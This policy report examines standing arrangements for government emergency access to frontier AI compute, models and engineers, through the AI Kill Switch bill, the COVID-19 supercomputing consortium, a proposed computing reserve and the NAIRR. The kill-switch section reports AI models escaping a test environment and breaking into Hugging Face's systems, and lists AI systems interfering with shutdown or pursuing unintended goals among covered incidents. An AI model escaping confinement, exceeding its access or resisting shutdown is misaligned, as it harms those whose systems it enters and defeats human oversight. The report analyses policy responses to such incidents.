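# Standing emergency access to frontier AI compute, models and expertise

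## What emergency access to frontier AI means and why governments might arrange it in advance

Emergency access to frontier AI is a government's ability to use, within hours or days of a crisis, AI systems that it does not own. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability available at the time, and the companies that train such models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are frontier developers. Running a frontier model takes compute, meaning specialised chips in data centres or processing time on them, and people who know how the model behaves. A government can normally buy these like any other large customer, but this is harder when it needs a lot of both at once, on terms nobody has discussed, while other customers are using them.

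One answer is a standing arrangement, which is an agreement, programme or legal power that is in place and in some regular use before a crisis. A formal step called activation then switches it from ordinary to emergency use.

### Who holds the models, the chips and the expertise

Companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, while private ones grew by 2.7. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of all AI compute, by Epoch AI's count.

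The figures for expertise are rougher. About 63 per cent of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 2 per cent to government, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The skill of running a frontier model at scale is probably even more concentrated, since few people outside the developers have had a chance to learn it.

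Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A government that wants more access to Anthropic's models than Anthropic has the compute to provide may therefore have to negotiate with Amazon or Google as well.

A government would want the developer to provide accounts on its most capable model, including any version it withholds from the public, and usage terms (the contractual limits on what a customer may do with a model) that permit the emergency work. The government would usually not need the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because the developer can run the model and answer requests over a network. It would want the weights if the work had to happen on a classified network, or if officials feared that the developer might withdraw the service. It would want the cloud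 company to provide chips that already have power, cooling and a network connection. The engineers would set up the work, recognise when the model has gone wrong and check its output before anyone relies on it.

### Using a model, examining it and stopping it

Access here means using a model to do work. Governments also examine models before release to check whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and some legislators want a power to switch models off. Public discussion tends to conflate these three activities, which involve the same companies and often the same officials but have different requirements.

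Pre-release evaluation needs very little compute. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that a government cluster for testing frontier models would need only 128 to 512 top-end chips. It also calls for extreme security around those chips, because some tests require the model weights, which a foreign state would want to steal. An evaluation produces a report, and an agency with excellent evaluators may still have no contract, spare capacity or permission to use the model for anything else.

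The clearest example of emergency shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, pursuing goals its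 developer did not intend, or causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct.

The procedure favours speed, because a company must comply with an order even while it asks the Secretary to reconsider. It has 48 hours to make that request, which fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended.

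Sponsors of the "AI Kill Switch" bill cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. The bill might not have applied to the breach anyway, since it excludes incidents inside structured testing and the breach began in a test.

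The bill would not let the government use a model. Officials could order a company to cut a system's computing power, but they would gain no claim on the freed chips. Shutdowns can also block access. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after the government judged their safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents (Lieu, 2026, *AI is already too powerful*). A model that is dangerous for that reason is also one defenders would want during a cyberattack, so one department could remove a tool another was relying on. The House bill only partly addresses this problem by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

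Lieu criticized the June directive because officials had to improvise with a trade instrument designed for something else. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu wrote. Lieu was writing about switching models off, but the point applies at least as well to using them, because the government then needs a company's active help and not just its obedience.

### The case for preparing

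*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and systematic version of that argument, and much of the later discussion follows it. The paper divides an emergency into detection, escalation and response, and uses three hypothetical scenarios to examine where each would fail: a company loses control of a system that is speeding up its own research; a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model; and users strip the safeguards from a model with public weights and use it to make biological weapons. The failures are mundane. An employee sees the danger first and does not know whom to tell. A junior official hears the warning and cannot find the right superior, or finds one who does not see why faster AI research is a security matter.

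Since the government might have only "days or weeks" to respond, Wasil and colleagues wanted it to prepare in advance. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, inspectors inside the companies, an office for AI emergencies, regular drills, and written plans with agreed triggers and contact details for AI companies and compute providers.

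The paper offers only limited support for emergency access, for two reasons. Its evidence is scenario analysis, which can reveal gaps such as a missing telephone number but not how often anyone would need the number. Also, a frontier model is the source of the danger in each main scenario, so the responses are mostly restraints. In the first, the government should halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours, and only assembling experts resembles access. Still, an office that knows whom to call at each company to order a halt, and under what authority, could just as easily use those contacts to ask for help.

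Since 2024, the US government has made the most progress on evaluating models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a federal cyber defence body had run tabletop exercises on AI incidents. But CSET found that critical information about frontier models remained inside the companies, and it was still recommending that the Department of Homeland Security take the lead on AI emergencies. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists called for at least $67 million and listed protocols for emergency model access among the things to develop. Executive Order 14409 has since addressed government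 access to frontier models.

### What has to be ready

Quick access depends on five conditions, and a gap in any one of them can hold up the rest.

1. Legal authority. Officials need a law or a signed agreement under which they may ask for the service, pay for it and, if it comes to that, insist. One candidate is the rated order, which a company must fill ahead of its other business under the Defense Production Act.
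2. Contract terms and price. The parties have to settle what the government may do with the model, what it pays, who compensates the customers it displaces, and who is liable if a repair written by the model stops a hospital's equipment.
3. Technical connection and security. Accounts, network links and a protected place to work must exist. If the government is to hold weights, this becomes the slowest condition of all: CSET warned that even the option of securing some weights against state-level attackers could take years to develop.
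4. Cleared people. The engineers must be known, willing and vetted, and some officials must understand what they are asking for.
5. Practice. The people involved should have gone through activation together at least once.

A statute can meet the first condition without meeting the others, which also decay over time. Passwords expire, engineers change jobs, developers replace one model with another that has a different interface, and the official who negotiated the contract moves to a new department. People who use an arrangement every week notice a fault because their work stops, but a fault in a power that exists only on paper goes unnoticed until someone invokes it. Wasil and colleagues made the related case for drills, which test procedures, train staff and expose weak points, and they noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's own 2023 review listed exercises among its significant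 gaps. They did not measure how much drills help, though the argument is plausible given how organisations behave. Routine use by a few dozen researchers proves that the accounts work, but not that a data centre can clear thousands of chips in a day, so the surge has to be rehearsed as well.

Rapid AI progress may leave governments less time to negotiate access during a crisis. In an intelligence explosion, which remains hypothetical, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster still. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, one generation of models doubles or triples the speed of a company's research, the next multiplies it by ten, and within days to months the system far surpasses the best human scientists. They present these numbers as plausible but do not estimate their likelihood. At ten times the old pace, three weeks of contract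 talks would span thirty weeks' worth of progress. By the end of the talks, the model named in the contract may be obsolete, the attackers may have a better one, and the government may understand its own needs less well than when it started.

### An invented example

Suppose automated attacks begin to hit the software that hospitals and power companies use, and the attackers' AI finds new flaws faster than the vendors can repair them. The government wants a model that can find these flaws, which its developer offers only to vetted customers because it could also be used to exploit them. It also wants 20,000 AI chips for ten days, to run many copies of the model across a large body of code, and 40 engineers to direct the work and test the repairs. The power to shut down AI models might help if the attackers were renting one from an American company, but it would not stop copies running on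 their own machines or repair the vulnerable software.

The request is small relative to the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A request for 20,000 chips of that class is a little over 0.1 per cent of the total. Anthropic alone probably had access to a million or more at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cost is also manageable. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another, which comes to less than $6 per chip-hour. At that rate, ten days on 20,000 chips, or 4.8 million chip-hours, would cost under $28 million. The obstacle is that the chips are already in use. Epoch AI described supply as tight in May 2026, with rental prices up about 30 per cent that year, so a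 current user would have to agree to give up some chips.

The table shows how the response might run if nobody had arranged anything. Day 0 is the day officials recognise the attacks.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies agree who leads and what to ask for | Days 0–3 | Assumed |
| Lawyers find an authority to act and money to pay | Days 3–10 | Assumed |
| Government, developer and cloud company negotiate usage terms, price and liability | Days 10–31 | Assumed |
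| Cloud company moves other customers off 20,000 installed chips | Days 31–45 | Assumed |
| Alternative: cloud company installs new chips after delivery | Weeks to about three months | Sourced: the cloud company CoreWeave's disclosures in 2025, reported by Epoch AI |
| Engineers connect the model to the affected code and check security | Days 31–45 | Assumed |
| Officials recruit and vet 40 outside engineers | Days 3–63 | Assumed; security clearances can take longer |
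| Alternative: government builds a high-security site to hold the weights | Construction starts after 12–18 months | Sourced: a planned schedule from the Federation of American Scientists, not a measured time |
| Team tries the procedure at one hospital | 3 days | Assumed |
| Main repair work | 10 days | Set by the example |

If the engineers can start without full vetting, the trial begins on day 45 and the repairs end on day 58. If they must wait for full vetting, the repairs end on day 76. Most of these durations are guesses, so the totals are not reliable forecasts, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Even if every assumed figure were halved, the work would finish on day 34 at the earliest.

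If the authority, contract, connections and vetting were instead all in place on day 0, agencies would still need three days to decide and, after an assumed 14 days for clearing the chips, three more for the trial. Clearing the chips would then be by far the longest wait, and it is the one that a contract for priority use could shorten by setting the notice period in advance.

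## The COVID-19 supercomputing consortium and the proposed computing reserve

In March 2020 the White House, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and IBM improvised the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers. The first project started 15 days after IBM began exploring the idea. In the invented example, improvising took 45 days just to reach a trial, and that may be too long an estimate for a real emergency. But the consortium was fast partly because it left out price, liability, secrecy and ownership of results, and a response to a cyberattack would have to address at least some of them.

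### Fifteen days in March

*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is a day-by-day account by the consortium's organisers. When IBM and others in the field began talking on 11 March, several institutions were already offering help. The NSF had opened its machines to coronavirus research on 5 March, Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits, and the Department of Energy was organising its own laboratories. Researchers had to know about each offer and apply for it separately. IBM wanted them to be able to apply for all of the offers in one place.

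Michael Rosenfield of IBM put the idea to the department's laboratories over the weekend of 14 March. They ran the two most powerful supercomputers in the world at the time. On 17 March Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, took it to Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, who assigned a White House official to set up the consortium and brought in the Department of Energy's leadership. Manish Parashar, who ran the NSF's computing infrastructure office, suggested handling applications through XSEDE, an NSF project that already shared out supercomputer time among academics and dealt with nearly 2,000 requests a year. The XSEDE team "basically built the portal for the consortium over a weekend", Parashar recalled in the National Science Foundation's *Why are supercomputers so important for COVID-19 research?*

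President Trump announced the consortium on Sunday 22 March. Its website opened the next day, the first proposal arrived on 24 March, and the first project began on 26 March. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by 15 April and 100 by 9 May.

Setting up the consortium would have taken longer without XSEDE, and personal contacts helped too. The Belfer Center's *Research Communities*, a first-hand account by an official who helped set it up, credits an ongoing dialogue between competing companies, with the government as neutral convener. The official has an obvious reason to view the convener's role favorably, but the dates are consistent with the account. IBM went from talking to the national laboratories to talking to the White House in about three days, apparently because its people already knew whom to call.

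### From proposal to machine

Research teams applied through the XSEDE site, describing their planned work and the computing they needed. Scientists then judged each proposal on its likely benefit to the COVID-19 response, its technical feasibility, whether it needed a supercomputer, the team's experience with such machines, and the amount of computing it would use.

The reviewers met every day at 11 a.m., according to *University of Virginia Simulating COVID-19 Interventions on Bridges*, an account from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, one of the hosts. They sent their recommendations to a matching committee of representatives from the organisations that supplied the machines. The committee settled each project's allocation by that afternoon. It could give a team the system requested or another that suited the work, and the machine might be available as early as the next morning.

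Before starting, the team had to go through the host's ordinary approval process and sign its access agreement. The organisers expected this to be slow, but the hosts prioritised these teams and it typically took a day or two. Gil later said that the members had done everything "without exchange of money or contracts" (Route Fifty, 2021). That was true between the members, but each researcher did sign an agreement with the host, using a procedure the host had run many times before.

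NERSC, a Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, initially set aside up to 1.25 million node-hours on its Cori machine for consortium projects, about what 140 of Cori's individual computers, or nodes, could deliver in a year. It also gave the projects faster queues and help from its staff.

The organisers measured the pool's computing power in petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point. At launch the pool comprised 16 systems with more than 330 petaflops, 775,000 processor cores and 34,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models), according to insideHPC's *IBM, DOE Launch COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). By July Japan's Fugaku, by then the world's fastest supercomputer, had joined, and Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*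 (2020) reported at least 485 petaflops and more than 65 active projects. A year after launch the consortium had 43 members, 600 petaflops and more than 90 projects. By late 2021 it had supported over 115 projects, according to Brase and colleagues. The COVID-19 HPC Consortium website gives similar but undated totals of 42 members, 114 projects and 603 petaflops.

These totals overstate what researchers received. The petaflops describe whole machines, but members offered "portions" of their systems, as Route Fifty's *HPC resources for COVID-19 research* (2020) noted. The total size of these portions is unclear because the consortium never connected its members' machines to a common accounting system. Brase and colleagues regretted this, partly because such a system would have shown how much computing the projects used.

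### What the projects produced

The consortium reviewed over 200 proposals and supported a little more than half of them. By the end of 2021, the projects had yielded over 70 publications, datasets and other products. Much of the work was a search for drugs. A team at the University of Tennessee used computers to predict which compounds might block the virus, and laboratory tests then showed that three approved drugs made live coronavirus less infectious. Two of the compounds the team identified were in clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote. At Mount Sinai, researchers made 35 billion predictions about drug combinations, narrowed them to about ten pairs and began testing those in the laboratory.

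Other teams worked on hospital care and planning. Engineers at Duke University simulated air flow through a ventilator so that doctors could share it between patients whose lungs had different resistance, and used that work to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorisation. A group in San Diego forecast hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths for California counties, and the state health department published the model on its website.

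It is hard to show that any of this changed the course of the pandemic. A drug in a trial has not yet helped anyone outside the trial, and an application for authorisation does not show that a hospital ever used the method. Brase and colleagues called the direct, near-term effect "mixed" and said the patient-related projects, which had the shortest path to such an effect, had been less successful than the rest. That is a fairly damaging admission, because they were arguing for a permanent successor. Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* made the same argument to the public, but with a stronger claim, crediting the consortium with modelling that sped up vaccine development.

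Nobody seems to have estimated what the same scientists would have achieved without the consortium. Some would have found a machine anyway, since the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, for instance, also continued to offer time for COVID-19 work through its usual channels. The consortium shortened the search for a machine and brought in companies and foreign centres that an American academic could not normally have used for free.

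The organisers attributed the weak results in patient care to medical groups having less experience with supercomputers, being unable to get or freely use patient data, and the consortium having few links to doctors and emergency managers. Little of their explanation concerned computing power. Brase and colleagues thought that working earlier with the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could have significantly increased the consortium's impact. The consortium responded well to scientists who brought it questions, but it had no comparable way to find out what a hospital or health department needed and assign someone to do it.

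### What it cost to go without contracts

The members agreed only to a short statement of intent. They would provide computing and expertise free to COVID-19 researchers, take part at their own risk and without liability to each other, and not try to influence or restrict one another. This could work because each member decided for itself what to give, everyone felt the same urgency, and no money changed hands. Most of the government and university machines were already running at public expense, so the agencies could redirect time on them without new funding.

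In 2021 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published a plan for a permanent version of the consortium, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*. The council acknowledged that the consortium had delayed the work of scientists who normally used the machines and had significantly increased staff workload, but it gave no figures for either. It also worried that long-term competitiveness could suffer if the government kept handling emergencies this way.

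The consortium also had no formal agreements on confidential data or ownership of inventions, so it could support only open research that the scientists would publish. A drug company that wanted to keep a promising compound to itself could not take part. Brase and colleagues thought this restriction probably reduced the consortium's effect on treatments and patient care, and they wanted a "lightweight framework" for proprietary work next time. The council listed other uses that the consortium's model could not serve adequately, including cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, and many tasks in homeland security and defence.

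Several of the organisers' other lessons concern things they lacked that could have been ready beforehand. They would have liked standing permission to use the government's own supercomputers, permanent staff to run the reviews, and existing agreements with the health agencies. The National Science Foundation's *COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* added datasets and software set up before a crisis. These largely match the conditions for quick access to frontier AI.

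### The blueprint for a reserve

The council's plan, published in October 2021, drew on the consortium's experience and on seven responses to a public request for ideas. None of the big cloud companies submitted its own response. Two of the consortium's organisers, Parashar and Barbara Helland of the Department of Energy, were on the writing team, so the plan is partly the organisers' own assessment of the consortium.

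The proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve was modeled on the United States Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and sailors that the military can call on in wartime. The council also mentioned the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a similar arrangement for airliners. The computing reserve would consist mostly of computers that do other work in normal times, together with the software, data and people needed to use them in an emergency.

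Under the plan, resource providers in government, universities, companies and non-profits would supply the machines and expertise. Researchers with proposals relevant to the crisis would use them. A programme office would sign up the providers, negotiate the agreements and run the reserve.

The council suggested an exchange for federally funded centres. When a centre bought a new machine, the government would pay to add and run some extra capacity. In ordinary times the centre would use the extra processors for its own work. In an emergency it would hand over a much larger share of the whole machine, with the staff to support it. If, say, the government paid for 200 extra processors on a machine of 1,000, the centre would have all 1,200 in a normal year and might hand over 600 in a crisis. The council did not say how large the emergency share should be. The exchange avoids keeping a reserve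 of idle computers, which are expensive and go out of date. The extra capacity also compensates the centre's regular users in advance for the interruption, which the consortium never did.

The council estimated that the programme office would cost $2 million a year and the software linking the machines another $2 million. The main expense would be the extra capacity, at 20 per cent of an agency's annual investment in computing resources. An agency that spends $100 million a year would need another $20 million. The council based the percentage on agencies' experience with similar models, which it did not name.

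Between crises, the programme office would recruit providers, settle how to handle confidential data, and hold at least one exercise a year. The exercises would test the software and introduce the machines' operators to the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and emergency managers who would need them. The office would also write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. It would start the approval process when a crisis met the activation criteria, and could also ask for activation in a case that nobody had planned for. A separate federal body would decide. The council did not name this body, which is a significant gap because the plan is meant to save time.

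The plan also did not fully settle whether a provider could refuse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a computer maker and founding member of the consortium, told the council that providers should not be able to opt out when their resources matched a need. It also warned that a crisis might disable some of the computers in the reserve. The council relied on paid commitments and other incentives, and did not propose a power to compel anyone.

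### Why nobody built it

The reserve is still not a working service, but the government created a pilot programme office, whose manager took the idea to academic computing centres. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that hosts the office, lists two activities for it: a tabletop exercise in August 2024 and a workshop in March 2025.

Cohen and Patel ran the exercise, which they describe in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024). Twenty experts, mostly from government agencies, discussed two scenarios, a large leak of liquid natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier, but did not move any calculations between machines. Cohen and Patel called the reserve "not yet an operational entity" and used the day to find out what the agencies thought it should be.

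The agencies had not decided which emergencies the reserve should respond to. FEMA had more than a dozen open at the time, and participants agreed that the reserve should not respond to all of them but should act more than once per pandemic. They also could not say whether it should mainly support research, such as predicting an eruption's effect on the global atmosphere, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes.

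The participants saw legal authority as the main obstacle. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly with enough effort, but getting permission to share resources could take months and might require action by Congress or the president, even during a crisis. Conflicting data rules added to the difficulty, since some agencies must publish their data and others must keep theirs private. The group was small and largely chosen by the sponsor, but its members worked for the agencies that would have to sign any agreement.

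Seven months later the DECIDE Workshop (2025), a meeting of researchers, officials and industry experts on computing for emergency decisions, found "a clear need to create and establish" the reserve, which implies that it did not yet exist. The workshop recommended exercises twice a year, permanent teams with funding for several years, and a coordinating body. The exercises would partly be meant to show whether a response was feasible in ten minutes or in three months, which suggests that people knew little about how quickly the reserve could respond.

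Congress does not appear to have appropriated money for the proposed reserve. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) divides a $7.8 billion request for federal computing research into 12 programme areas, and the reserve is not one of them.

No official seems to have explained publicly why the plan stalled, but its design suggests some reasons. The 20 per cent would come out of each agency's computing budget every year, while the benefit would come rarely and often go to another agency's mission. The agencies had not agreed which emergencies to cover, so a budget office could not easily judge whether the sum was right. The urgency had also faded. Cohen and Patel note that applications to the consortium dwindled by themselves, and this removed the best argument for spending the money. The programme office and the linking software would have cost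 only $4 million a year, so expense alone does not explain well why even those were not built.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

The consortium's portal and daily meetings would transfer easily to emergency access to frontier AI. An agency could run a single application portal for several frontier developers and cloud companies, with reviewers on call and standard access agreements ready to sign. The consortium is good evidence that a single portal saves time, since the same agencies had been making separate offers only days earlier.

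In 2020 the host lent processor time and the researchers brought their own software. In an AI emergency, however, the government would most want the supplier's AI model. Because the same model could help an attacker, its developer would want to know who was using it and for what. The developer could hardly promise, as the consortium's members did, not to restrict anyone else in the group, because its usage terms are restrictions. The parties would have to negotiate that point, preferably before the emergency.

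Rivalry caused the consortium little trouble, even though Amazon, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Microsoft all had seats on its executive board. The companies gave away little that a competitor could use, and the results were public anyway. The matching committee would be hard to copy. Its members came from the suppliers and had to know each team's needs to match it with a machine. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sat on such a committee during a cyberattack, each could learn where the others' models had failed and which hospitals had unrepaired security flaws. Government staff could do the matching instead and tell each supplier only about its own part, but they would need enough technical knowledge to do it well.

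The need for secrecy is a stronger reason than rivalry not to reuse the consortium's 2020 terms. The consortium required work that scientists could publish, but a team repairing hospital software has to keep the flaws secret until they are fixed. Secret projects also need vetted staff and protected machines, and arranging these would use up much of the time that the consortium saved. Teams repairing software that is already public could work under lighter rules than teams handling intelligence, so it would be a mistake to apply the strictest rules to every AI emergency.

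A company might well donate computing for a short emergency. The 20,000 chips in the invented example would cost under $28 million for ten days, not much more than the $20 million in cloud credits that Google alone was offering in 2020. The difficulty would be with the customers already using the chips. Academics whose projects waited in 2020 had little recourse, but a business paying for AI capacity has a contract, and somebody must compensate it for the interruption. Paid contracts for priority use address this problem directly.

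OpenAI has asked for a different remedy. In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators under government control, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The letter's best evidence is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because the machine was already there. Dedicated machines would avoid displacing commercial customers and could meet the security rules. OpenAI would also benefit, since a government with more secure chips can run more of the company's models. Unlike stored oil, however, AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that bought a stockpile would have to keep replacing it and find everyday work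 for it. The council's proposal of shared machines with paid-for extra capacity handles that problem better, if the sharing can satisfy the security rules.

Neither plan provides for the regular use that XSEDE already had when the pandemic began. The nearest counterpart in AI is the National AI Research Resource, which connects researchers with computing from public and private suppliers. Government Executive (2026) reported that the programme is moving from a pilot to a permanent part of the NSF.

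## The National AI Research Resource as a source of emergency computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the NSF, gives researchers and teachers in the United States free use of computing, AI models and data that federal agencies and companies contribute. It already has a portal, reviewers, and hosts who know how to admit new users, which is much of what the COVID-19 consortium borrowed from XSEDE. But its best chips would cover only about 7 per cent of the hypothetical request for 20,000 chips, and its published rules do not appear to let anyone reassign them in an emergency.

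### A programme without a statute

Congress asked for a study of the NAIRR but has not formally established it. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, directed the NSF to set up a task force to study whether such a resource was feasible, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, following an executive order by President Biden, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the pilot. The White House plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability".

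The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive, but was still taking proposals in June. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that the NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*). The center will coordinate the suppliers, build a single portal, and train and support users.

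NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the center, does not allow any of the $35 million to be spent on buying or operating the machines that researchers use. Other federal programmes pay for those, and companies contribute their share in kind. Even if the award could be spent on chips, it would not go far in an emergency. It averages $7 million a year, which would rent 20,000 chips for 58 hours at $6 per chip-hour, slightly more than Anthropic's rental rate.

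The CREATE AI Act would put the NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026, but LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB2385* (2025), showed no further action by early September. Senators from both parties had reintroduced their own version in April. Roll Call (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would establish the NAIRR and override many state AI laws. Combining the two could make the NAIRR, which is uncontroversial, depend on the controversial proposal to override state laws.

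For now, the center's funding depends on its performance, the NAIRR's priorities and the money available, and the NSF will review it after two years. A statute would make the programme more dependable, but it would not necessarily add an emergency role. The committee's summary of the CREATE AI Act describes wider access to computing and data for research and does not mention emergencies.

### What the partners supply

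*Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) lists 14 federal agencies as partners in the pilot, including the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. The list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, which houses the federal cyber defence agency and FEMA. The COVID-19 consortium's organisers wished they had involved FEMA earlier.

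The company partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but researchers cannot request resources from all of them. In a set of slides from January, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) list models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and cloud computing from IBM, Microsoft and a smaller company, Voltage Park. They mark the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "On Pause", without giving a reason. The donations may have run out. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a page for applicants, warned in 2024 that some resources might leave the pilot once projects had claimed everything on offer.

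Most of the chips on the list are in federally funded university supercomputers. The pilot also has some specialised facilities, including a secure environment for statistical work on federal data.

### How researchers get time

A research team submits a proposal of up to three pages explaining its goal, the computing it needs, the support it expects and its experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held roughly monthly. A matching committee, with a representative from every supplier, then assigns successful projects to machines and may change the amount or type of computing they get. Applicants receive a decision within three months, and connecting them to the machine takes another one to three weeks.

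Teams that only want to test their software can ask for a start-up project, which lasts up to three months on a single resource. They fill in an online form, and reviewers answer within two weeks.

Allocation staff can work faster than this. The NSF also runs ACCESS, the successor to XSEDE, which allocates time on some of the same machines. Applicants describe their project in three or four sentences and attach a CV, and ACCESS approves most requests in under 24 hours, according to NJEdge (2026), a network that serves New Jersey's universities. The largest requests need a ten-page proposal and a panel review, so the 24-hour figure is weak evidence of how quickly ACCESS would handle a request for a whole supercomputer. But it suggests that the NAIRR's three months come mostly from the monthly round and the competition for scarce machines, and an emergency procedure could bypass both.

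A federal agency could apply to the NAIRR Pilot, at least under the 2024 rules. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* from that year lists federal, state and local agencies as eligible and sets no upper limit on a request. But the work must be research or teaching with an AI component, and the results must be openly available.

### What an emergency rule would need

No procedure for stopping one project to make room for another appears in the instructions to applicants, the FAQ or the duties the NSF has set for the operations center. The matching committee can reduce a request or move it to a different machine, but it does this before the project starts.

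The nearest working model is at NERSC, the Department of Energy centre that gave computing time to the COVID-19 consortium. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes how the centre takes back some of the time of projects that have used too little of it during the first three quarters of the year, and puts it in a reserve pool for other projects. Users know the rule beforehand and the schedule is public, which probably makes the loss easier to accept. However, NERSC reclaims underused time on a timetable, whereas an emergency reallocation would take chips from people who were using them well.

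Even without such a rule, the hosts could voluntarily redirect computing time, as they did in March 2020. But each host would decide for itself how much to give, so nobody could plan on the total.

To turn goodwill into a commitment, the NSF would first have to define the conditions for emergency use and name an official who could activate it. The agreements with the hosts would have to specify how much of each machine the government could claim and how quickly. The terms for ordinary users would need to provide for warning of an interruption, time to save their work and the later return of lost hours. If each host promised half of its best chips within 24 hours, the government would get 680 chips the next day, and a researcher who lost ten days in March might get them back in June.

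The NAIRR would also need a confidential route for applications. It currently publishes the name of each project's leader, and the NAIRR Pilot told its first applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from several sites would read the proposals. A proposal to repair a hospital's software would almost certainly have to describe the software's flaws. The pilot already lets applicants who want only government-funded machines ask the matching committee to hide their proposals from the companies. That would partly keep rival developers from learning about each other's failures.

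Finally, company contributions would need a stated quantity and notice period, and everyone would have to rehearse. The coming year is a good time to settle all this. Under the schedule in the call for bids, the center must give the NSF a plan for allocations and user support 12 months after the award, around September 2027, and should finish taking over the pilot's work a year later. Adding an emergency procedure to a plan the staff must write anyway would be easier than renegotiating with every host later.

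### How many chips the NAIRR has

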